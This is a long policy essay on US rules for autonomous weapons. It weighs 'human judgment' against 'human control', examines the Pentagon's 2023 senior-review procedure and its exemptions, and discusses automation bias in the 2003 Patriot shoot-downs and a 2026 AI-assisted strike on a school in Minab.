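A requirement for human approval sounds like a way to set that missing minimum. The 2018 paper contains a good argument against relying on it. An operator might have control over every aspect of a weapon, the United States wrote, but one who "is only reflexively pressing a button to approve strikes" that the system recommends is exercising little judgment, if any. The same passage argues that automation can improve judgment, by taking over basic tasks and leaving the operator more time to understand the wider situation. (The paper makes both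 points as part of the American case against the word "control".)

By this reasoning, a human approval counts as judgment only if the person could have refused for a reason. The person therefore needs time to review the decision and some source of information besides the machine's recommendation.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. Michael Horowitz, the official who oversaw the 2023 directive, studied it in a military setting with Lauren Kahn. Their *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and could change their answers after seeing advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to over-trust it,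 and the effect levelled off among those who knew most.

That is encouraging for a policy that relies on training, as long as the training goes well past the basics. But the participants were members of the public answering a survey, with no commander waiting and no lives depending on their answers.

A small medical trial from 2025 is less encouraging. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six cases to diagnose with advice from ChatGPT. The doctors had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. Half received ChatGPT's ordinary advice, and half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The first group scored about 85 percent and the second about 73 percent. The trial had no group without AI advice, so it can't show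 how the doctors would have done alone, and diagnosis differs from targeting. Still, the flawed advice lowered the scores of professionals who were working within their own expertise and had been trained to evaluate AI output.

### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

The best-known military cases come from the invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. On 23 March 2003, a Patriot system classified a returning British Tornado as an anti-radar missile diving at the battery. The Patriot crew, who had about a minute to decide, accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen. A British board of inquiry found that the crew's training had concentrated on recognizing generic threats rather than spotting false alarms. The board also thought the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed.

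Ten days later another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None*, the system was tracking what looked like a ballistic missile, and an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" in preparation. The battery was in automatic mode, so the missiles launched although nobody had decided to fire.

The operators who fired on the Tornado approved a wrong recommendation, but in the F/A-18 case the people in charge didn't understand what their own order would trigger. The directive's rule about showing who performs which action is meant to prevent that misunderstanding.

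The 2018 paper draws on studies of the Patriot accidents to argue that operator error is often behind such failures, and that better training and adherence to procedure could prevent them. This is true but incomplete, because in both accidents the system erred first, and the crews had seconds or minutes to catch the error with little independent information. Somewhat awkwardly, the paper earlier cites the Patriot as an example of a weapon for which less human involvement might be more appropriate. Both descriptions can be right, since a system may be better than any human gunner at hitting missiles and still misidentify an aircraft. A crew that has seen it identify targets correctly many times will find it hard to doubt the next identification.

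### The dispute over targeting in Iran

The American air campaign against Iran in 2026 raised the same issue on a much larger scale. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites White House figures that US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. That averages about one target every four minutes around the clock, though many people worked in parallel and planners had prepared many targets before the war. Officials credited the Maven Smart System with helping to identify targets and choose weapons. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign as head of US Central Command, said such tools let leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react".

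The argument about human judgment centres on one strike. On 28 February, the first day of the war, at least one US missile hit a primary school in the city of Minab, an Associated Press (2026) reconstruction found. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, and other counts exceed 170. US responsibility is not seriously in doubt, though the Associated Press found in July that the administration had still not directly accepted blame. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. Three sources told Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*, that the military's own early damage assessments also indicated US responsibility within a week of the strike.

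The immediate cause is fairly clear too, although the Pentagon has not confirmed it. The school stood on the site of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and American targeting data was out of date. A US official and a person familiar with the targeting similarly told The Washington Post (2026) that the cause was probably an intelligence error.

Whether AI contributed is much less certain. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) summarizes what people involved in the internal review told Bloomberg. They said that military records still labelled the school as a Guard facility, that Maven included it among the sites it recommended for the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. They also said that specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site. If this is right, Minab is close to a textbook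 case of automation bias.

Other sources disagree. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed human analysts, who missed new walls and a separate entrance in satellite images and overlooked public information about the school. They said the compound had probably been on a list the military built up over decades, and that lawyers and other reviewers had chances to catch the mistake. Officials quoted by the New York Times also thought new technology was an unlikely cause.

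A third account complicates both. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relates that, according to three sources who spoke to CNN, officials ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. They did so for the sake of "expediency", even though the targeting platform contained alerts. That would be nearly the opposite of automation bias, since people would have dismissed a machine's alerts rather than deferred to it. The accounts could all be true, because staff could trust a system's recommendations and still click past its warnings. But all of them rest on anonymous sources, and as of late October the Pentagon had not published its findings.

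The data error matters more to the question of judgment than the dispute over Maven may suggest. Even a reviewer who completely distrusted Maven would have found the same wrong label if they had checked its recommendation against the same military database. Only an independent source, such as recent imagery or an internet search, could have exposed the error, so adding another approver who looks at the same screen does very little.

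The directive probably had little bearing on the strike. A cruise missile fired at a target that people chose fits the semi-autonomous class, and Maven, on the most natural reading, isn't a weapon system. The law of war still applied in full. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. The UN mission went further and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, though "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply.

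Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not independently select targets and that human commanders decide on strikes, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. David Petraeus, the retired general, has also said he believes a person made the final call at Minab. They may well be right, but a person can press a button reflexively, as the 2018 paper pointed out, so human approval doesn't settle whether anyone exercised judgment. Witnesses similarly told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough, Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

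Since the strike, Central Command, the Maven office and the software's maker, Palantir, have made dozens of changes to the system. It can now reassess underlying intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is civilian, though it still can't correct the military's authoritative databases by itself. These changes follow the more hopeful part of the American argument, that automation can give people better grounds for judgment. Whether they work depends on what reviewers do with the flags, so investigators would need to know how long each reviewer looked at a target, what else they consulted, and how often they rejected a recommendation.

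## Why the United States says "judgment" and not "control"

The United States argues against "human control" as an international standard, starting from the point that control can mean very little. A person who approves a strike by pressing a button controls the weapon, at least in the ordinary sense. The United States made its case most fully in its 2018 paper on human-machine interaction, under the heading "The Misplaced Focus of 'Human Control'", where it wrote that an emphasis on control "would obscure rather than clarify the genuine challenges in this area".

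According to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2014), most of the states that spoke at the first Geneva meeting in 2014 stressed meaningful human control, while the US delegation cited the directive's "appropriate" levels of human judgment. In *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW*, Meier (2016), speaking for the delegation, called "meaningful human control" subjective and hard to understand. He said it was more useful to talk about judgment because the relationship between people and a weapon extends through its whole development and use.

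The US complaint about subjectivity is weak because "appropriate", the adjective in its own standard, is also subjective. Meier's other point is true, but it doesn't obviously favour either word. An engineer who sets how closely a signal must match before a munition dives both judges what the weapon should do and controls what it will do later.

The adjective isn't really the problem anyway. A summary of a March 2016 meeting, the ICRC's *Expert Meeting on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, records broad agreement among government experts on keeping "meaningful", "appropriate" or "effective" human control. (The ICRC is the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war.) The United States could have asked for "appropriate human control" and kept all its flexibility. It objects to the noun, and its reasons, put in order, run like this:

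1. Control over a weapon is only a means. The aim is that force does what the commander intends.
2. An operator can have full control of a weapon and use almost no judgment.
3. Less manual control can make force more accurate, which brings it closer to what the commander intends.
4. The law of war doesn't require human control as such, so a "control" standard would add a new legal duty.
5. So the standard for the human role should concern judgment over the use of force, and not control over the weapon.

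### If control is only a means

The United States accepts that control can help people follow the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions, but insists that it "is not, and should not be, an end in itself". The 2018 paper gives the example of a US Air Force system that takes over an aircraft when a crash into the ground is imminent, then hands it back to the pilot once the danger is past. The pilot loses control for a few seconds, but the aircraft does what the pilot would want.

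This is a good example but an easy one, because the engineers knew in advance that the pilot would intend to avoid hitting the ground. Suppose instead that a munition detects a bus parked beside the radar it is meant to strike. Its programmers may not have foreseen the bus, and the commander may not know what to do about it without seeing it.

Critics also question the value of judgment that a person can't act on. A commander who hears of a ceasefire ten minutes after launching an unsupervised munition can judge that the attack should stop but has no way to stop it. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states in September to keep a line in their draft text about the ability to "deactivate or neutralize" an autonomous weapon. Another wording under discussion that week would have had people "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment throughout the operation".

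Singapore objected to the second wording, as the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows. Its delegate said that the phrase seemed to imply constant human control, which contradicts the notion of autonomy, and that nobody could apply it in air defence, where a person has only seconds to respond.

Singapore is right about air defence, but its objection is weaker for a weapon that searches for hours. Nobody can recall an artillery shell either, but a shell usually lands within a minute or two, and the facts seldom change in that time. A Harpy can stay in the air for nine hours. The directive's limits on time and area will end a search that has gone on too long, but they don't help if a ceasefire begins ten minutes into the search. The United States says that a strike after a ceasefire could count as an unintended engagement. By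 its own test, then, force will sometimes follow the commander's intention only if somebody can call the weapon off, so even if control is only a means, it is sometimes a necessary one.

### The operator who only presses a button

The 2018 paper's operator, who approves strikes by reflex, has plenty of control and hardly any judgment. Few people on the other side would deny it. Some states add a word such as "meaningful" or "effective" precisely to stress that control must not be illusory, as Human Rights Watch (2018) told the expert group. The roboticist Noel Sharkey, in ICRAC's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, grades human control by level, and cites the Patriot shoot-downs as errors that came from demanding a fast veto. (ICRAC, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, is a group of academics who campaign on these weapons.)

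Horowitz and Scharre made a similar argument in a 2015 CNAS primer on meaningful human control. They proposed that operators must know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the attack is lawful, and must make informed, conscious decisions, which excludes pressing the button by reflex.

The button example is an argument against requiring "human control" with no adjective, which most opponents of the American position are not asking for. The example also shows only that control does not guarantee judgment. To justify leaving control out of the standard, the United States has to show that people can exercise enough judgment without it.

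An American official could answer that if "meaningful" just means "with judgment", the standard may as well say "judgment". But Human Rights Watch (2016) argued that meaningful human control "guarantees that human perception and judgment inform the decision" to use lethal force in a specific instance. On this view, a standard that mentions only judgment lacks that guarantee. Human Rights Watch (2020) therefore called "control" the stronger word, and estimated that at least three-quarters of states had made human control their focus.

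Giving an operator control over a strike does not guarantee real oversight, and neither does the American requirement of "judgment." In the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani cite Israel's Lavender system, which produced tens of thousands of potential human targets in Gaza. According to the accounts they rely on, operators often spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a strike. Mako and Al-Thani acknowledge that Israel's systems and rules differ from American ones, but they think the case shows how "appropriate levels of human judgment" can become nominal oversight when targets come too fast.

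### More accurate with nobody steering

Guided weapons are the best evidence that people can give up manual control and better achieve what they intended. The United States cites the Hellfire and Javelin missiles, which home in on targets that a person has identified. It also cites the HARM, an anti-radar missile, and the SMArt 155, an artillery shell, both of which sense a programmed category of target and guide themselves to it. In the American view, such weapons carry out the user's decision better than an unguided bomb would, without taking any decision away from people.

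Horowitz told Schneider that militaries with precision weapons no longer need the area bombing of the Second World War. Another 2018 paper from the United States argued that autonomy could save lives in armed conflict, much as it might reduce the risk of car accidents.

This argument is more persuasive about hitting a target than about choosing one. A Hellfire's accuracy protects civilians when a person has first picked the right vehicle. A radar-homing missile is just as accurate when the radar is on a school roof. Of the four American examples, the Hellfire and the Javelin show that people can stop steering a weapon after they choose its target. The other two come closer to showing that people can stop choosing individual targets, though users normally fire these weapons at a place where they expect a target to be.

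The United States wants to use autonomous functions to engage specific targets that the commander or operator "did not know of" when activating the weapon, a use listed in its *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020). People therefore exercise all their judgment about such a target before anyone knows it exists.

Campaigners worded their own phrase, "meaningful human control", partly to prevent this. Article 36, a British group that did much to spread the term, has called for such control "over individual attacks", according to Roff and Moyes's *Meaningful Human Control*. At the September 2026 talks, Bangladesh likewise warned against human involvement that is "merely remote or procedural". Israel took the opposite view, saying that people might exercise judgment through design, operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate the weapon, without supervising it throughout.

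The ICRC's position falls between them. It told the same meeting that the law of war "requires humans to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack", but not necessarily to control the weapon directly.

This concedes a good deal to the United States, since nobody needs to steer the weapon by hand. The remaining disagreement is largely about how big one attack can be. Suppose a brigade launches 20 radar-hunting munitions over a province for nine hours. If that is one attack, a single judgment before launch may cover it. If each dive is an attack, nobody has made a specific judgment about most of them. Choosing between the words "judgment" and "control" does not settle how to count attacks. The ICRC tries to address this by limiting the weapon, including its number of engagements. It would also restrict targets to things that are military by nature, such as a tank,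 and exclude those that are military only because of how someone is using them, such as a house with a sniper in it.

### Whether "control" would add to the law

In September 2020 the US delegation told the expert group that the law of war "does not establish a requirement for 'human control' as such" (*Agenda item 5(a)*, 2020). The 2018 paper had argued that past weapons treaties contain no broad standards for how people control weapons and instead aim at results, such as sparing civilians. The United States (2019) also called existing law a comprehensive framework for autonomy in weapons, which would make a control rule unnecessary.

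The ICRC disputes that requiring control over a weapon's effects adds anything to existing law. It derives the requirement from rules under which an attacker must be able to anticipate, direct and limit what a weapon does. The text of the 1977 protocol, which the United States has not ratified, gives this good support because it prohibits attacks with weapons whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the protocol requires. The treaties also contain no general requirement of "human judgment" in those words. The United States infers one from the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions, much as the ICRC infers control over effects from the same rules.

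Rebecca Crootof, a law professor, proposed another way to address the difficulty in a 2016 essay, *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*. She argued that existing law should set the minimum for any reading of the phrase, so that a demand for control could not weaken the protections civilians already have.

Pakistan gave a blunter answer in March 2026. According to *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (Varella, 2026), its delegation said that states should ask whether the new safeguards can meet the challenges of this century, not whether particular words already appear in the law. Pakistan has a point, because states hold such talks partly to decide whether they need new law. The American premise may be true of a strict rule, such as one that requires a live link to every weapon, but a new duty isn't necessarily a bad one.

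Some people want the word "control" because they fear that nobody will answer for what an autonomous weapon does. In the 2018 paper, the United States replied that machines are "not intervening moral agents", so the people who decide to use a weapon remain responsible for that decision, whether or not they steer the weapon. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues instead that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control.

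These claims are partly about different things. A rule can make the commander responsible for every launch, but a criminal court would usually also have to find that the commander meant to hit civilians, or at least knew of the risk and ignored it. If a well-tested munition unexpectedly hits a clinic, the commander may be formally responsible without being guilty of a crime. Manual control would make it easier to tell what someone meant to do, but it would not remove the problem, since operators who steer their weapons also make honest mistakes.

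### Does the word protect freedom to build weapons?

Critics suspect that the United States prefers "judgment" because that term would restrict fewer weapons. In March 2026 its delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". Varella, who writes for a disarmament campaign, links the rejection to the US government's hostility towards AI companies that limit how the military may use their products.

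The link to the companies is speculation, but the United States is fairly open about wanting room to develop weapons. According to Mako and Al-Thani, it argues at every session that fixed control standards would weaken its forces against enemies who face no such limits. Meier told the 2016 meeting that the directive "neither encourages nor prohibits" future autonomous weapons.

A claim can be true even if a government has a self-interested reason for making it, so the motive does not refute the argument about buttons or guided missiles. But it is a reason to read the proposed replacement closely. "Good faith" describes the state of mind of the person judging. A commander who honestly but badly misjudges what a munition will find has still acted in good faith, so protecting civilians would depend mostly on the words "and care".

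Human Rights Watch seems less attached to a particular word than this history suggests. Its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) asked for a ban on any system that by its nature rules out meaningful human control. The organization was equally willing to use the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", and said that the characterization matters more than the term. By September, though, the order of the words was also in dispute. The chair had changed "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". Israel welcomed the change because it thought the old order suggested continuous human control over the weapon. Human Rights Watch wanted "human" to apply to both nouns, presumably because the new order leaves room for control by something else.

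### A busy operator and a careful commander

Two hypothetical cases show what the formulas would permit. In the first, an operator at a console commands a group of armed drones and can steer every drone and abort every attack. Software marks a vehicle as hostile every 20 seconds, and over a six-hour shift the operator approves all 1,080 without looking at anything else.

A bare rule of "human control" permits this. "Meaningful human control", as Horowitz and Scharre explained it in 2015, forbids it because the decisions aren't informed. Under the American standard, the drones may comply even though the operator is exercising hardly any judgment, which is the problem the 2018 paper describes. The directive requires only that engineers design the weapon to *allow* judgment, and this operator could have slowed down and looked. The fault would then lie with the operator, who also has a duty to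 take appropriate care. If the software doesn't let the operator slow down, the design fails as well.

In the second case, a commander wants to destroy three radars at a military airfield on an island with no civilians. The staff spend two days studying recent images and shipping routes. They confine three munitions to a square five kilometres wide for 30 minutes and launch them with no radio link, so nobody can intervene after launch.

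The American standard permits this attack, though the munitions would need senior review first. A rule requiring control over the weapon itself, or the ability to deactivate it at any time, would forbid the attack. The ICRC's test would probably allow it, because the staff could anticipate and limit the effects. Under Article 36's phrase, whether the attack is allowed depends on whether three munitions striking three radars count as one attack.

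The careful commander is clearly less dangerous to civilians than the busy operator, which is the best argument for the American choice of "judgment". But the island setting favors that argument. Over a populated province, with a nine-hour window, the same commander could spend the same two days planning and still have little idea what the munitions would encounter.

### American texts that do say "control"

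The Pentagon's own definitions use the word "control". According to the Department of Defense, a semi-autonomous weapon may track targets and time its own shots, "provided that operator control is retained over the decision to select" targets. The operator controls a decision rather than the machine, so the phrase roughly fits the American distinction. But it also shows that "control" need not mean steering by hand, and much of the 2018 paper depends on that narrower meaning. The paper alternates between "control" and "manual control", and its arguments about guided missiles and responsibility are much stronger against manual control.

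In the same paper, the United States uses "control" approvingly, writing that smart weapons have "increased the degree of control that States exercise over the use of force". Such an increase is close to what many supporters of meaningful human control want. If the term is good enough to describe guided missiles, it's hard to see why it would be unhelpful in a rule.

The 2012 directive also included "loss of control of the system" among the things designers and testers should guard against. In the matching passages, the 2023 version instead has "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system". This is narrower because a weapon can also get out of control through a malfunction, without outside interference, although the directive's rules on failures still cover that. The Pentagon didn't say why it changed the wording. According to Scharre, a more practical change is that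 some defensive weapons that are exempt from senior review no longer need people nearby who could shut them down by hand, although an operator must still supervise them.

The June 2026 White House memorandum uses the word "control" in two ways. Its definition of the chain of command refers to the people through whom "authority, direction, and control is exercised". This is control over subordinates and has no bearing on whether anyone controls a weapon. Its definition of "controllability", which military AI must have, is more awkward for the American position because it requires that people be able to monitor a system's operation and its results, and "take corrective action as needed".

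Nobody can monitor the operation of a munition that has no radio link. If the Pentagon applied this definition to each weapon in flight, it would be requiring more than the directive does, and roughly what the United States had refused in Geneva three months before. But the text doesn't require that reading. "Corrective action as needed" could mean fixing the software after a bad strike, which would make a fleet of munitions controllable even if no single munition was.

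These uses weaken the claim that "control" is too confusing a word for a standard, since the United States keeps finding it useful. They don't refute the claim that judgment matters more than manual control.

### "Mindful" instead of "meaningful"

In *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Arthur Holland Michel (2026) would keep the word "control" but replace "meaningful". He complains that "meaningful" has come to cover everything from a hand on the trigger to an engineer writing code years earlier. He also finds the word too passive, because a user might have every means of control, including "a kill-switch that you'll never touch", and be under no obligation to think.

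Under "mindful human control", the user would have to be present, conscious and undistracted, and deliberately decide on each use of force. Users would also have to notice when they were, for example, tired or biased towards certain kinds of target, and when they didn't know enough to decide. Holland Michel suggests that designers could help by building in steps that force people to think. For example, an interface might not accept an approval until the user had checked through other sources that no civilians were near the target. Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute has proposed a similar idea, "meaningful human deliberation".

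A mindfulness standard deals with the operator who acts by reflex better than either established phrase does. It combines the American idea that the operator's thinking is what counts with the other side's idea that the operator must also be in control. Holland Michel's claim that mindfulness sets a "measurable" bar is harder to believe. An investigator can measure how long an operator looked at a target and how many recommendations they rejected, but not whether their mind wandered.

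He also writes that it is "impossible to rush a mindful act", which he considers an advantage. It is an advantage in a planned strike, but a ship's crew with five seconds to stop a missile can't deliberate about each shot. The rule would therefore have to either forbid the gun's automatic mode or count the decision to switch it on as the mindful act. The second option puts the judgment before the engagement, where the United States already allows it.

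Holland Michel admits that it may be too late to change the vocabulary of the talks, and suggests using mindfulness as a standard for reviewing incidents instead. The Pentagon could require the forced cross-check under the directive's present wording, because the cross-check is a feature of an interface and the directive already requires engineers to design weapons that allow judgment.

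## What the senior review asks and which weapons are exempt

The senior review requires someone other than an autonomous weapon's builders to decide whether the weapon allows appropriate levels of human judgment. *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (Kahn, 2023) describes the review as extra scrutiny on top of the approvals that every weapon needs.

The Department of Defense's 2023 directive sets out the procedure in paragraphs 1.2.c and 1.2.d and in Section 4. In June 2026, the White House ordered a rewrite of the directive and told the Pentagon to review it every year, so the procedure may soon change.

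### Who approves, and when

Before formal development, a weapon needs the approval of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. It needs approval again before fielding, when the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. At each stage, any one of the three reviewers can stop the weapon.

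For the largest programs, formal development begins at "Milestone B", the decision to start detailed engineering of a weapon the department intends to produce. For other programs, it begins after the preliminary design review, which ends the phase of trying out the technology and reducing its risks. A laboratory can therefore build an autonomous prototype and fly it on a test range before any of the three officials has reviewed it.

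Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, as opposed to tests, exercises or experiments. The definition applies no matter how the department acquired the weapon, and it explicitly includes prototypes. If a service sends ten experimental munitions to a war zone for use against the enemy, it is fielding them and needs approval first.

The service that wants the weapon sends its request to the office of the under secretary for policy. According to Scharre, the 2012 version didn't say where to send a request or whom to ask whether a weapon needed the review. The 2023 version created a working group to help with both problems. Its members represent the three under secretaries, the department's lawyers, its AI office, its operational testers and four parts of the Joint Staff, and all must be government employees or serving members of the military. The group gathers information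 for the officials but doesn't decide anything. It also tells a service whether a weapon needs the review, but only if the service asks. Human Rights Watch wanted the Pentagon to make clear who determines when a review is necessary, but the directive still doesn't specify this.

### The two lists

Before formal development, the three officials have to verify that:

1. The design has what commanders and operators need to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment, given how the military expects to plan for and use the weapon.
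2. The weapon will complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits that its users intend, or else stop or get new input from an operator.
3. The design and the concept for using it together account for risks to people and things that aren't targets.
4. The design, including its safety features and its protection against tampering and hacking, minimizes the probability and consequences of failures.
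5. Plans exist to test the weapon under realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to it.
6. If the weapon contains AI, plans exist to keep it consistent with the Pentagon's ethical principles and strategy for AI.
7. Lawyers have completed a preliminary legal review.

Before fielding, they have to verify that:

1. The weapon's capabilities, interfaces, doctrine, tactics and training demonstrably allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment, and to use the weapon carefully and lawfully.
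2. The safety and security measures are in place, and someone is monitoring for changes in surroundings, data or use that could cause failures.
3. Tests have assessed the weapon's performance under realistic conditions, and have shown that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.
4. Operators and commanders have, and use, adequate training, tactics and doctrine on what the weapon's autonomy can and can't do.
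5. Trained operators can readily understand the weapon, see its status, and switch its functions on and off.
6. If the weapon contains AI, its use will be consistent with the same principles and strategy.
7. Lawyers have completed the full legal review.

The judgment standard is the first item on both lists, but it is harder to meet at the second stage. The first stage requires a design that "incorporates the necessary capabilities" for judgment, which engineers can show with drawings and a description of the controls. The second requires that the equipment, training and doctrine "have been demonstrated" to allow it. A munition with an adequate planning screen could pass the first stage and fail the second because crews in trials skipped the screen or had not been taught what it was for.

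The limits on time and area, and the risks to non-targets, appear only in the first list. This could matter for weapons that the Pentagon buys ready-made. The directive requires both reviews if the department will both develop and field a weapon, which suggests that a drone bought finished needs only the second. If so, officials would approve that drone without an explicit check on how long or how widely it can search. The omission is odd, although the drone would still have to meet the general rule on time and area in paragraph 1.2.a, and a competent reviewer would surely ask about those limits.

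### The four exemptions

Paragraph 1.2.d exempts four kinds of weapon from the senior review.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt as long as they have no autonomous mode. An operator has selected the target, so a person has already made the decision the review is mainly about. This is the only exemption that covers lethal force against people.

Operator-supervised weapons are exempt when they defend a base, ship or other platform with people in it against "time-critical or saturation attacks", which come too fast or in numbers too large for people to handle one by one. The weapons target objects, and a person can stop them if something goes wrong. Aegis and Patriot don't qualify for the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons because they have autonomous modes, but both can still qualify as supervised defences. The weapon doesn't have to be at the place it defends. For example, a launcher 30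 kilometres away may fire using data from the base's radar.

Operator-supervised weapons are also exempt when they defend deployed vehicles or vessels with nobody aboard. The argument for this exemption is weaker, because losing an uncrewed boat costs money rather than lives, and its owners could more easily risk that loss while a person decides whether to fire. Yet the exemption is worded more loosely because, as Scharre noticed, it omits the restriction to local defence against time-critical or saturation attacks.

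Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment are exempt from the senior review, even if nobody supervises them. The Department of Defense's 2012 text gave "some forms of electronic attack" as an example, which would include jamming a radar. The reason is presumably that a jammed radar works again when the jamming stops.

No exemption covers an autonomous weapon that selects people as targets, even under supervision. Suppose a base installs a gun that detects intruders and fires at them by itself, while a guard watches, ready to switch it off. The gun needs both approvals even though it is purely defensive and supervised. If it could fire only at incoming drones, it would be exempt.

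The distinction between people and equipment protects people less than it seems to, though, because equipment ("materiel" in the directive) often has people inside. Scharre's examples of materiel targets include aircraft and vehicles. A supervised system that shoots down a crewed aircraft while defending a base is therefore attacking materiel and can be exempt. The Patriot in automatic mode, which killed a Navy pilot in 2003, fits this exemption when it defends a base.

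Human Rights Watch accepts that an exemption for defence against objects may be legitimate. It calls the exempt defences semi-autonomous, but the directive classes them as autonomous. It objects that the Pentagon may still develop and use weapons aimed at people once senior officials approve them, and wants those weapons prohibited rather than subject to approval.

All four exemptions depend on how the military intends to use the weapon. Before 2023, Scharre writes, there was "no box to check" in the buying process, so a program could move ahead without anyone considering whether it needed the review. Since 2023, the directive has required documentation of a weapon's intended use, but it doesn't require anyone outside the program to check that record.

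### Modified weapons and urgent need

A modified version of an approved weapon needs a new review, at both stages, if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets, or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those of the version the officials approved. Scharre calls this addition "particularly consequential". Because the comparison is with the approved version rather than the latest one, a year of small software updates could add up to a substantial difference even if no single update made one, so someone has to track the cumulative changes.

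The rule seems to apply only to modified versions. If an enemy starts using unforeseen decoys, an unmodified munition keeps its approval, although the monitoring rules may lead to new tests.

Adding an autonomous mode to a weapon that never had one also triggers the review, unless an exemption applies. Kahn points out that this holds even if the weapon has been in service for years. Human Rights Watch connects the rule to the criticism that early armed drones escaped proper review because the military had first deployed them unarmed, for surveillance.

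In cases of "urgent military need", any of the three under secretaries or the Vice Chairman may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review. The directive doesn't define urgency or set an expiry date for waivers. Human Rights Watch lists the waiver provision among the directive's significant loopholes.

A waiver can remove the requirements of Section 4 and paragraph 1.2.c, which means both approvals and both lists. Paragraph 1.2.a, the testing rules in Section 3, and the services' duty to carry out legal reviews still apply. So a weapon with a waiver must still allow appropriate levels of human judgment, but the three officials don't have to check that it does, which leaves the check to the service that urgently wants the weapon.

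### Looser or tighter than in 2012?

Horowitz told reporters that the 2023 update "doesn't change the approval requirements", according to Breaking Defense (2023). Scharre also finds the review largely unchanged in essence. Three officials still approve each weapon twice, but many details surrounding those approvals have changed.

| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Approving officials | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, technology and logistics, and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, at both stages | Policy under secretary and Vice Chairman at both stages, with the research chief before development and the acquisition chief before fielding |
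| Items to check | Five before development, six before fielding | Seven at each stage |
| Supervised defences exempt from review | Those defending crewed sites, or crewed platforms from on board | Also networked defences based elsewhere, and those defending uncrewed vehicles |
| Changes to an approved weapon | No rule on when a new review is due | New review if the weapon differs substantially |
| Waiver | The three officials request it together, and the legal review stays | Any one official may request it, with no stated exception |

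The change of officials is mostly administrative. The Pentagon split its acquisition and technology office in two in 2018, so the directive had to divide that office's duties. Replacing the Chairman with the Vice Chairman moves the decision down one level.

The exemptions are looser than those in the old directive. Scharre's example is a supervised weapon such as Aegis on an uncrewed vessel, which used to need senior approval and now doesn't. A supervisor at a distant command post depends on a data link, which an enemy launching a mass attack has strong reason to jam.

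For weapons that go through the review, most of the changes make it stricter. The items on non-targets and AI are new, as are the geographic limits, the monitoring and the test of how fast engineers can reprogram the weapon. The judgment item now refers to how the military expects to use the weapon, which Scharre welcomes because use can affect a weapon's safety and even its lawfulness. The 2023 lists also make a smaller improvement by calling for designs that minimize both the probability and the consequences of failures, where the 2012 lists said "the probability or consequences".

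The definition of an unintended engagement now refers to force "against" unintended targets instead of force "resulting in damage to" them. Human Rights Watch fears that the new wording leaves out harm to bystanders and damage to civilian infrastructure that hurts people later. A Pentagon official replied that the aim was to broaden the term. The fear looks overstated, because both versions of the definition also include unacceptable collateral damage, and the new item on non-targets makes reviewers consider bystanders directly.

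The old waiver could not remove the legal review, but the 2023 text drops that limit. The change may matter little, since the services have to review the legality of their weapons anyway. But the Pentagon's General Counsel coordinates on the legality of weapons that services submit for senior review, and a service with a waiver doesn't have to submit its weapon.

Kahn and Human Rights Watch disagree about whether a clearer review procedure is good. Kahn writes that some Pentagon leaders had read the 2012 review as a "de-facto bureaucratic barricade" against autonomous weapons, and welcomes the new text for correcting them. Human Rights Watch warns that the more specific procedures may help speed up the development of such weapons. Both are probably right about the effect, because program managers are more likely to submit a weapon for review when they know where to send the form and what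 the reviewers will look for.

### A radar-hunting munition goes through the review

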